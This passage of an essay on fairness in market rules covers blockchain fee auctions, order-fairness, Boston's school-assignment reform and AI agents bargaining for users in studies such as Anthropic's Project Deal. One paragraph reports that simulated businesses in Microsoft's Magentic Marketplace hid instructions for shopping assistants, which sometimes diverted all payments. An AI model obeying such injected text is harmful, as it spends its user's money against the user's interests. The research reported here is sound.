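Messias and Ferreira Torres's data end five months before the switch. The best available evidence on how the new auction might work comes from Base, which already ordered transactions by fee. In July 2025, Base replaced one auction every two seconds with one every 200 milliseconds. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, compared 3,032 searchers with other accounts that had been similarly active. They estimate that the change reduced the searchers' fees by 0.187 gwei per unit of gas, or 59 percent of their previous average.

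Shorter auctions leave rivals less time to compete for the same opportunity, so Arbitrum's operator may have to choose between higher revenue and faster ordering. The paper's model suggests that going below 200 milliseconds would reduce fees further, but by less and less. All three researchers work for Offchain Labs, which has an interest in the subject, although their estimates come from public data on another company's network.

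Speed still decided some contests on Base. In at most 1.9 to 2.7 percent of contested opportunities by value, a transaction with a higher fee failed because one with a lower fee had landed earlier. Arrival time also matters when traders offer no extra fee, which Capponi and Zhu say is common for some kinds of MEV.

Fee auctions do not necessarily reduce spam either. According to *To Wait or To Probe*, a single successful arbitrage on Base can involve about 350 failed attempts. Arbitrum differs in its round length and its boost for waiting transactions, so its numbers may be different. But if its searchers respond the same way, the new auction could admit more bidders and still fill blocks with failed attempts.

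### When "first" has no consistent meaning

All three rules rely on the sequencer's record of when transactions arrived, even if only to break ties or assign transactions to a round. With one sequencer, "first" has a clear meaning, but users have to trust the operator, who could put a friend's transaction ahead of Ann's and claim that the friend's arrived earlier.

Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus*, studied how a network could avoid relying on one machine. Many machines receive the transactions, each notes the order in which they arrived, and the network combines these lists. A natural requirement is that if a large enough share of machines received transaction X before Y, then X must come before Y in the final order. Even if every machine is honest, this can be impossible. Suppose three machines receive three transactions as follows:

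| Machine | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Machines 1 and 3 received X before Y, machines 1 and 2 received Y before Z, and machines 2 and 3 received Z before X. Each of these orderings has a two-thirds majority, but no single order can satisfy all three. The majority orderings form a cycle even though each machine's own list is consistent. The same thing can happen in elections, where it is known as the Condorcet paradox.

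Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. If ten machines receive ten transactions in the same rotating pattern, nine of them receive each transaction before the next one, and nine receive the last before the first. Only requiring unanimity rules out such cycles, but that would leave most close races undecided.

Kelkar and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement. If enough machines received X before Y, the network may not put X in a later block than Y, but it may put both in the same block. Transactions that form a cycle go into a block together, and another rule, such as a lottery or a comparison of fees, has to settle their order within it. Messias and Ferreira Torres point out that protocols of this kind tend to be more complex and slower, and often need several sequencers where Arbitrum has one.

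Order fairness limits what a dishonest operator can do to honest users, but it does not reduce differences in speed between those users. If a trader has faster connections than Ann to most of the machines, the trader's transaction reaches them first, and the protocol would have to put it ahead of hers.

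## School choice in Boston: one rule for all parents, and its replacement

Boston's public schools removed one kind of advantage, whereas each change to Arbitrum's ordering rule passed the advantage from one capability to another. Until 2005, the city's system for assigning children to schools rewarded parents who knew how to fill in the application form strategically. The rule that replaced it gives them nothing to gain from doing so, and nobody has to identify those parents for it to work.

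### The old rule

Parents listed up to five schools in order of preference. Each school had a priority order for pupils, which the district set. Children already at the school or at one that fed into it came first, followed by those with a brother or sister there. For half of the seats, living within walking distance also counted. A random lottery number broke ties. As Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, describe, the district then filled the seats in rounds:

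1. In the first round, only first choices counted. Each school gave its seats to the pupils who had listed it first, in order of priority, until it ran out of seats or of such pupils.
2. In the second round, pupils without a place tried their second choices, but could get only the seats left over from the first.
3. The rounds continued with third, fourth and fifth choices.

Every place was final as soon as a school gave it out. Economists call this rule the Boston mechanism, or immediate acceptance.

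Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and three pupils all prefer A to B and B to C. Pupil 3 has the highest priority at A, and pupil 1 ranks above pupil 2 at B. If everyone lists the schools honestly, pupil 3 gets A in the first round, pupil 1 gets B in the second, and pupil 2 gets C.

Pupil 2's parents expect this and list B first. Pupil 3 still gets A, but pupil 2 now gets B in the first round because nobody else has listed it first. B is full by the time pupil 1 tries it, so pupil 1 goes to C, despite having a better claim to B than pupil 2.

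The old rule satisfies anonymity, as long as a pupil's priorities count as part of the input along with the list. Pupil 1 could also have secured a place at B by listing it first. Pupil 1's parents only needed to know that their child would not get into A and would lose priority at B by listing it second.

### Deferred acceptance

Boston replaced this rule with deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It uses the same lists and priorities:

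1. Each pupil applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is already holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the others.
3. This continues until no school rejects anyone. Only then do the places become final.

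If pupil 2 lists B first under this rule, B provisionally accepts pupil 2. A rejects pupil 1, who then applies to B. Since pupil 1 has higher priority, B accepts pupil 1 and rejects pupil 2. Pupil 2 then applies to A, which also rejects them, and ends up at C, just as if the parents had been honest.

| | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old rule, everyone honest | B | C | A |
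| Old rule, pupil 2 lists B first | C | B | A |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | B | C | A |
| Deferred acceptance, pupil 2 lists B first | B | C | A |

Trying for A first doesn't reduce a pupil's chances at B, because B admits pupils by priority, regardless of who applied earlier, much as the order of bids doesn't matter in a batch auction. Deferred acceptance is therefore strategy-proof for pupils, which means nobody can get a better school by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and separately Alvin Roth, proved this in the early 1980s. The result assumes that pupils may list as many schools as they like. With a limit of five, a pupil whose five favourites are all popular might still have to leave one out to make room for a safer school.

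The district also knows who its pupils are, so a family can't enter the same child several times under invented names. Blockchains lack this advantage.

### Two kinds of parents

Some Boston parents understood the old rule well. The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, advised them either to list a less popular school first or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. In its own guide, the district told parents who wanted a better chance of their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools". When the economists first met district staff, the staff doubted that parents were being strategic. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the staff named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every nearby family listed it first, and the staff said of course not, because families couldn't get in without priority.

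Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues could not see what families really wanted, so they looked for a mistake that did not depend on a family's preferences. They called a school overdemanded if more pupils listed it first than it had seats. Such a school fills up in the first round, so anyone who lists it second wastes that choice.

Many parents avoided this mistake at well-known local schools. At the Lyndon, which had 50 seats, 151 pupils listed the school first but only 45 listed it second. Parents applying to schools that admitted pupils from the whole city were less careful. At the Timilty, a middle school with 263 seats, 618 pupils listed it first and 536 second, and none of the 536 could get in through their second choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that these parents lacked the support of a neighbourhood group.

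In the 2001–02 data, 2,910 of the 15,135 pupils listed two overdemanded schools as their top two choices, and 782 of them (27 percent) got none of the schools on their list. Fewer than 2 percent of the other pupils got none of the schools they listed.

Most of this gap would exist without the mistake, because pupils who apply to popular schools are more likely to be rejected under any rule. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that removing the wasted second choice from the lists of the 782 would have given only 63 of them a place at a school they had listed. That is a lower bound on the harm, since families could go wrong in other ways, but measuring the rest would require assumptions about what families wanted. The effect was strongest among high school applicants. Of the 204 left without a place, 46 would have got one.

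Even some of these lists may have been reasonable at the time. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda 2009; journal version 2011) points out that a family might have had good reason to expect that a school would not be overdemanded that year. The data show clearly that parents differed in how well they played, but less clearly how much this harmed the weaker players.

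### What strategic parents gain

Pathak and Sönmez (2008) modelled the advantage in *Leveling the Playing Field*. In their model, sincere families always report their true preferences. Sophisticated families know everyone's preferences and priorities, and submit whichever list gets them the best school. They looked for equilibria, in which no sophisticated family could do better by changing its list.

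According to the main theorem, the old rule assigns pupils as if the district had rewritten each school's priorities. All sophisticated pupils and the sincere pupils who like that school best come first, in their original order. Sincere pupils who like it second best come next, followed by those who like it third best, and so on. The equilibrium assignments are exactly those in which no pupil misses out on a school they prefer while someone with lower rewritten priority gets in.

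In the example, pupils 1 and 3 are both sincere and like B second best, so both drop behind pupil 2 there. Pupil 1 formally keeps priority at B, but it no longer has any effect. The sophisticated pupil gets this advantage by choosing which school to rank first, whereas a sincere pupil always ranks their favourite first.

There can be several equilibria, and in the one that is best for pupils, every sophisticated pupil does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. Pathak and Sönmez note that this could explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group opposed the change at a public hearing in 2005, saying "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources" so that parents could make an informed choice. They also show that when a sincere family becomes sophisticated, it does at least as well as before, but every family that was already sophisticated does no better and may do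 worse. Such groups may therefore not want to spread their knowledge widely.

If all families were equally sophisticated, the advantage would disappear. Haluk Ergin and Sönmez had already shown that every equilibrium of the old rule would then respect the original priorities, and no pupil would prefer it to the result of deferred acceptance. The unequal treatment in the theorem therefore depends on differences in capability as well as on the rule.

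Some sincere pupils can gain from the old rule too, at the expense of other sincere pupils who list the same school lower. The theorem also assumes that sophisticated families know far more than any real parent does. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (Çelebi, 2024) relaxes this assumption by modeling families who respond only to how hard each school was to get into the previous year. In the model, sincere pupils still eventually lose their priority to sophisticated ones.

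### Why Boston changed the rule

The Boston School Committee voted for the change in July 2005 on the recommendation of Superintendent Thomas Payzant. In his memo to the committee, he wrote that the most compelling argument for the change was that families could list their true choices without risking their chance of a place. He also wrote that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. The district also expected to be able to give parents clear advice and to learn from their lists which schools they really wanted.

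Parents at a public hearing described problems with the old system. One, who had been through the process twelve times with four children, said he had to tell callers, "don't make your first choice your first choice". He said this angered the parents who understood it and hurt those who didn't.

With the lists that families had submitted for elementary schools, the old rule gave 77.9 percent of pupils their stated first choice, and its replacement, deferred acceptance, would have given it to 73.7 percent. But parents who had followed the district's advice had listed a less popular school first, so their stated first choice may not have been the school they most wanted.

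A community task force had first recommended top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof like deferred acceptance but lets pupils trade priorities. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example. Pupil 1 has top priority at school A but prefers school B, while pupil 2 has top priority at B but prefers A. Deferred acceptance can leave both at the school they like less, because a third pupil ranks above pupil 2 at A. Top trading cycles lets them swap, so pupil 2 gets a seat at A despite having lower priority than the third pupil, who doesn't get in under either rule. Payzant objected that some priorities, such as having a sibling at the school, should not be open to trade. Both rules remove the strategic advantage, so the district had to choose between them on other grounds.

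### The case for the old rule

A strategic list can also convey useful information. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda consider three pupils who all prefer A to B and B to C, where no pupil has priority anywhere. The pupils differ only in how much they care, which the example expresses as a value for each school:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pupil 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pupil 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
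| Pupil 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance, everyone submits the same list and a lottery gives each pupil a one in three chance of each school, for an expected value of 1/3. Under the old rule, pupil 3 does best by listing B first and getting it for certain, which is worth 0.4. Pupils 1 and 2 then each have an even chance of A, which is worth 0.8 to them, so their expected value is also 0.4. All three are better off under the old rule because the pupil who minds least about missing A doesn't compete for it.

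Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda prove a general version of this. Suppose all pupils rank the schools in the same order, schools have no priorities, and pupils who place the same values on the schools follow the same strategy. Then every strategic pupil can expect to do at least as well under the old rule as under its replacement.

Sincere pupils can gain as well, because strategic ones avoid the most popular school. If the example has two seats per school and two pupils of each type, one sincere and one strategic, the sincere pupils of the first two types expect 0.36 instead of 0.33. The sincere pupil of the third type expects slightly less, 0.32. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) study large random markets in which many pupils share the same priority. They find that many sincere and many strategic pupils prefer the old rule, while many of both prefer deferred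 acceptance. So even if sincere pupils lose their priority, they do not all end up worse off.

This is a serious argument in cities where most families want the same few schools. But it depends on families having a fair idea of their chances, because a mechanism that lets people express how much they care is of limited use to those who misjudge what their lists will do. Che and colleagues report a study of New Haven, whose system also rewarded strategy, in which families' estimates of their chances were wrong by an average of 37 percentage points. The researchers estimated that these errors reduced families' welfare by 24 percent, compared with a case in which everyone was fully informed and strategic.

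### When honesty is safe but does not look safe

A strategy-proof rule protects only families who report their preferences honestly, and many don't. According to Che and colleagues, researchers have found people misreporting under such rules in laboratories and in real school systems, sometimes doing themselves considerable harm. Some people misunderstand the rule. Others dislike rejection so much that they avoid applying to schools likely to turn them down. In Chile, families overestimated their chances, stopped looking at schools too early and submitted lists that were too short.

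In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. A procedure meets it if, at any point where a person could first depart from honesty, the worst result they could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best they could get by departing.

Deferred acceptance fails this test, as pupil 2 in the first example shows. An honest list could lead to C, while listing B first could lead to B if pupil 3 unexpectedly wants C and pupil 1 takes A. A parent who compares these results may conclude that listing B first is safer. The comparison is misleading because each result depends on different lists from the other families. For any given set of their lists, an honest list does at least as well, but seeing this requires going through the cases one by one.

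A simpler procedure passes the test. Pupils could take turns in an order drawn by lot, each choosing from the seats that remain. A pupil whose turn has come can't gain by refusing their favourite available school. But a single order for all schools can't accommodate priorities that differ from school to school, such as priority for pupils with a sibling already there. The district would have to give up those priorities to make it this obvious that choosing honestly is best.

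### Where the remedy is not available

Strategy-proofness is possible in school choice because each family in the model cares only about where its own child goes. It is much harder to achieve when a single decision binds everyone. Suppose a rule picks one of at least three options for a whole group, each option can win, people may rank the options in any order, and nothing is left to chance. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if nobody can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule always picks one particular person's favorite option.

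Suppose Boston asked 100 families to vote on which of three sites should get a new school. If 40 prefer the first site, 35 the second and 25 the third, the first wins. If the 25 like the second site better than the first, they can make it win by voting for it. A different voting rule may fix this case, but according to the theorem, some family will be able to gain by misreporting under some other set of preferences, unless the rule lets one family always decide the outcome alone.

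Relaxing one of the conditions makes a strategy-proof rule possible. Drawing one ballot at random is strategy-proof, but it might choose a site that almost nobody wants. If all the possible sites lie along one street and every family prefers sites closer to its own favourite, the city can choose the middle favourite, and no family gains by misreporting its own. The success in Boston does not carry over to most votes, so a designer who wants to remove strategic advantages has to check what kind of decision is involved.

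### Advantages that remain

Deferred acceptance follows the district's priorities more faithfully than the old rule, including those that depend on where a family lives. In 2001–02, 27 percent of elementary pupils got their school through walk-zone priority, and another 12 percent had both a sibling there and a home in the walk zone. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues note that housing costs can act as an implicit price for a place at a good school. A family that can afford to live near a good school benefits under either rule.

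The old rule may have weakened this advantage slightly. A family that listed another school first risked losing its neighbourhood priority, which could free a seat for someone from elsewhere. Under deferred acceptance, a family can try for a better school and keep its claim to the local one. In an example by Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, a pupil living near the worst school has a 25 percent chance of getting into the best school under the old rule and 20 percent under deferred acceptance. But the pupil is also more likely to end up at the worst school under the old rule, at 67 percent instead of 50, so the overall benefit is very small.

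Boston later ended its walk-zone priority, the subject of *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*. Distance still matters without a formal priority, because children have to get to school every day. In England, about two thirds of the gap in quality between the schools that richer and poorer families choose comes from differences in the schools available nearby, according to a study cited by Che and colleagues.

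Families also differ in what they know about schools. When researchers in Charlotte, North Carolina, gave low-income parents information about test scores, more of those parents applied to schools with higher scores, and their children did better. A strategy-proof rule makes it safe for parents to list the schools they want, but they still need to know which schools are good and be able to reach them.

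## AI agents bargaining for people: the same market, unequal models

Under Boston's old school assignment rule, parents who were bad at strategy had to learn it or accept a worse result. AI agents let people delegate the strategic work instead. An agent here is a program that runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and can search, send messages and make deals for its user. If everyone had an equally good agent, people's own bargaining skill would matter much less. But some models bargain better than others, so delegation may only replace differences in people's skill with differences in their agents' skill.

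*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers.

### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran with 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office's messaging software, and the employees could not step in.

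Four versions of the market ran in parallel with the same participants. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants did not know how the runs differed. Only the deals from Run A counted. Its agents made 186, worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods.

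The software called on the agents in random order, so a fast reply gave no advantage, unlike in the races on the London Stock Exchange. Every agent also had the same moves available, unlike Ann and the ticket bot, but Haiku agents were worse than Opus agents at working out which message to send. They resembled the Boston parents who could have listed a safer school first but didn't know that they should.

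Because chance decided who got which model, the results cannot be due to keener bargainers choosing Opus. Anthropic estimated these differences:

| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
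| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 38% |

Opus users made more deals and got better prices as both buyers and sellers. These differences are statistically significant by the usual standard, a probability below 5 percent in the last column. For example, the same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

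An Opus seller received about 13 percent more and an Opus buyer paid about 12 percent less, relative to the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic compares the price differences with the median price of $12, which makes them look like a fifth of the price or more. The mean is a fairer comparison because the differences are also averages in dollars, which expensive items affect most.

The price estimates also have a weakness because models were assigned at random but deals were not. Opus agents may have earned more partly by spotting better opportunities. Comparing deals without adjusting for the item is even riskier. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from other Opus agents. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the adjusted estimate for buyers, probably in part because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

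Participants could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to be tougher. Those who told their agents to sell aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less either.

### Whether people noticed

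After the market closed, participants rated the fairness of the deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents' deals. Participants also ranked the four bundles of goods their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result.

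Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The survey is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because 28 people are too few to tell a modest preference from none. Seventeen preferred their Opus run and 11 preferred the other. If people had no tendency to prefer either run, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But if 61 percent of all people preferred their Opus run, the same share as in this sample, a survey would need roughly 170 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference.

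The fairness averages could also hide a difference, depending on what the ends of the scale meant. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer, Haiku users who felt cheated as sellers would have lowered the average and those who felt cheated as buyers would have raised it, leaving it near 4.

A customer in a real market would have even less information than the participants, who saw the results of all four runs side by side. Someone who sends one agent to one market gets one result and has nothing to compare it with.

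The experiment was a pilot in which volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, traded household goods with colleagues. One asked his agent to come across as nice and not as a haggler. Agents for competing businesses might exploit a weak opponent more ruthlessly. No market gave everyone Haiku, so the data cannot show how Haiku users would have done among themselves. Their losses were also simulated, because the goods changed hands on the terms of Run A, where everyone had Opus. Anthropic sells models and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that a better model earns its user money, although it published its data and full statistical results.

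### Why the first offer wins

Speed can become valuable again if a market does not control the order in which agents act. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistants shop for customers and other agents represent businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches a directory, writes to businesses, receives proposals and pays for one.

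Each customer wants certain items and amenities, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worth nothing. The customer's gain is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what a suitable purchase is worth, *F* is 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants tacos and outdoor seating, and the tacos cost $20 on average. A restaurant that offers both for $18 gives the customer a gain of $22. A restaurant that charges $18 but has no outdoor seating leaves the customer $18 worse off.

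Bansal and colleagues recorded how often assistants accepted the first, second and third proposals they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, assistants accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, calculated by dividing the acceptance rate of first proposals by that of third proposals. Rates of 90 and 3 percent, for example, would give a ratio of 30. GPT-4.1 fell below that range when it hired contractors, with rates of 60 and 13.3 percent and a ratio of 4.5. The ratio is undefined if a model never accepts a third proposal.

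This ratio does not measure quality. A customer who takes the first of three equally good offers loses nothing. Researchers would have to make the later offers better by known amounts, and see when the assistants switched, to find out how much quality the assistants would give up for speed. The experiment shows that assistants seldom waited to compare offers, which gives every business a strong reason to answer faster.

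Another result suggests that this haste may leave customers worse off. When Bansal and colleagues gave assistants 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply early and get the order. They have not isolated this cause, and a long list may also confuse a model.

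A marketplace could probably remove much of the advantage of speed by holding all proposals until a deadline, as a batch auction does, and then delivering them together in random order. In an experiment where three identical businesses appeared together in search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them almost evenly. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third one 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors, so the order would have to be random to keep one business from always benefiting. The experiment suggests that the models can compare options that arrive together, though it tested search results rather than proposals.

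Differences in skill would remain. Some of the simulated businesses claimed fake awards or hid instructions for the assistants in their business descriptions. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

### When a strong model meets a weak one

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models in a simpler setting. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggled over the price of one product, such as a phone, a car or a house. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. A lower price helped the buyer as much as it hurt the seller, so the agents could divide the gain but not increase it.

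Stronger models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. The researchers also had six versions of Qwen2.5 bargain with one another. These ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of unequal models against a baseline of deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model. Weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more when they replaced the buyer and received 7 to 14 percent less when they replaced the seller. The researchers call this a loss of profit, but their figures are percentages of the payment. A seller still has to cover the wholesale cost, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so real estate dominates these results, and they provide little evidence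 about the price of a phone.

Liang and Xu had their agents bargain over a product that the seller makes for $30 a unit and the buyer can resell for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. The agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. A poor choice of quantity leaves less profit for the two sides to share.

In one part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The buyer received the following share of the joint profit:

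| | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Each side gets a larger share by switching to GPT-5.2, whichever model the other side has. If both switch, however, the buyer's share falls only from 41.9 to 37.9 percent. Much of what each side gains from an upgrade disappears when the other side upgrades too, as in the speed race between trading firms. Better models also create some value, since two GPT-5.2 agents achieved 98.2 percent of the highest possible joint profit, compared with 94.0 percent for two GPT-5-mini agents.

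In this table, the seller's model also affects the discount more than the buyer's does, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found. The average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, and by 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

### Evidence that seems to disagree

Liang and Xu write that "capability promotes balanced outcomes rather than partisan ones", which seems to contradict these results. The remark comes from an additional test in which they raised the resale price to $120. The buyer's share was 67.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 50.4 percent for GPT-5-mini and 40.7 percent for GPT-5.2.

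Each model in this test bargained with a copy of itself, so the test cannot show what happens when a strong model meets a weak one. It also isn't good evidence of balance, because the middle model came closest to an equal split, and all three models gave the buyer about 40 percent at the original price of $60.

Models from different developers are harder to rank. Liang and Xu paired the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7 percent of the joint profit as a buyer and 47.9 percent as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 percent as a seller, although it was the most capable of the company's three models in the study. When Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, the buyer took 91.4 percent.

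A model's general ability is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will bargain. In these experiments, when models came from the same developer, the stronger one usually did better. When they come from different developers, habits such as how bold a model's opening offer is can matter more than its ability at other tasks.

Instructions also mattered more in this study than in Anthropic's market. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side as the rounds passed, which they call patience. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, and the model's capability tier for 8 percent. All the factors together explained only about 15 percent of the total variation. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's result because patience changes what each side stands to lose by waiting, and both agents know it, whereas an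 instruction to haggle hard changes neither side's position.

| Study | What the agents decide | Who bargains with whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Prices of real household goods | Two models from one developer, free to choose partners |
| Zhu and colleagues | The price of one product | Nine models, in assigned pairs |
| Liang and Xu | Quantity and total payment | Nine models, mostly with copies of themselves, and some unequal pairs |

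A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would pair weak and strong models from several developers, in both roles and with the same instructions, and have them bargain over price alone and over price and quantity together. If the same models came out ahead in both tasks, that would be good evidence of a general bargaining skill. A market of only weak models would show how much of their loss depends on facing stronger ones.

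Two other papers from 2026 give further reasons not to expect one simple ranking. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, stronger models took a similar share of the gain whatever an item was worth, while weaker models' shares varied more. DeepSeek-V3 got 55 percent when selling the cheapest items and 45 percent when selling the most expensive. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports that in all five models tested, who lacked information affected who gained, but in the opposite direction from what game theory predicts.

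### People without an agent

The gap may be widest between people who have an agent and people who have none. Economic theory suggests that people without agents could end up worse off than before. Suppose a car rental firm keeps its daily rate low and makes its money from an optional extra that customers have to cancel. If agents cancel it for half the customers, the firm may raise the daily rate for everyone.

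Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated such a market with newer open models. Six sellers rented cars to 200 customers, half of whom received an assistant. An assistant that could cancel the extra saved its user $13.70 a day when the sellers could not change their terms, but only $8.70 when they could change them in response. Part of the $8.70 came from lower bills, and the rest came from customers who would otherwise have failed to book a car and taken taxis.

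The sellers raised the daily rate, as the theory predicts, but they also cut their fees. For customers without an assistant, the lower fees roughly offset the higher rate. Their spending rose by an estimated $0.38 a day, with a margin of error that includes zero. The forecast increase, based on the same models' measured behaviour, was $3.60.

This is some reassurance that one person's agent need not make another person poorer. But the result depends heavily on how sellers set their fees. The simulated customers also read the small print on about 82 percent of days, whereas in studies of real shoppers the figure is 1 percent or less. Even when people without an assistant were not harmed, those with one ended up several dollars a day ahead of them.

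### Losses that are hard to see

In the other markets, participants at a disadvantage could usually tell. A small miner can count its blocks, a slow trading firm sees its orders fail, and the searcher on Arbitrum knew that Wintermute could outbid it. But someone whose AI agent sells a bike for $38 may be pleased with the price and never learn that another agent would have got $65.

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, fears a deeper version of this problem. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) distinguishes asymmetric information from what he calls asymmetric understanding. When information is asymmetric, both sides describe the world in the same terms, but one of them lacks a fact. A used-car dealer, for example, may know that the gearbox is failing when the buyer doesn't, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is, so she can ask for an inspection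 or a guarantee.

Understanding is asymmetric when one side can reliably predict the other's responses, but the other side's best picture of it is systematically wrong. Brunnermeier illustrates this with a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators first took AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move for a mistake and only later saw why it was strong. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may predict people well, while people cannot translate its decision rule into concepts they know.

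The usual remedies for hidden information then work less well. An audit helps only if the auditor can interpret what it reveals. The agent's own explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it is another output of the same system and may not describe what produced the decision. Brunnermeier expects that traders with weaker AI might leave such markets or move to venues that exclude AI traders, and that either would make it harder to find someone to trade with.

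He offers this as a speculative scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. The office market is not an example of it, because the agents haggled in plain English and Anthropic could measure the weaker model's losses in dollars by letting both models sell the same goods. The participants had no such comparison.

Visibly fair rules still protect people in such a market. A Haiku user can be confident that the operator has not given other agents a head start or hidden her listings, but she cannot tell from the rules whether to pay for a better model, bargain for herself or trade elsewhere. As Buterin argued, visible neutrality helps keep strangers in a shared mechanism. But people who cannot detect their losses will also stay, so the fact that they stay is poor evidence that the market serves them.

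A small, unnoticed loss isn't necessarily a great injustice. Each deal is voluntary, and a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike may still be better off than if she had kept it. There is more reason for concern when an agent handles most of a household's purchases for years, because losing a few percent on every transaction adds up.

Independent testers could reveal the losses by publishing what different models obtain for the same goods. They would not need to understand how the models decide. Brunnermeier notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before scientists explained how it works, and patients could rely on it because its effects are stable. An agent's behaviour, however, can change with a new version or a different opponent, so testers would have to repeat their work often.

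### What a marketplace could change

A marketplace could prevent some of the worst losses by checking each deal against limits that users set in advance. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the agent Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12 percent of cases. The check would apply to everyone and help weak agents most. When a deal is within both sides' limits, the check would not affect how they divide the gain.

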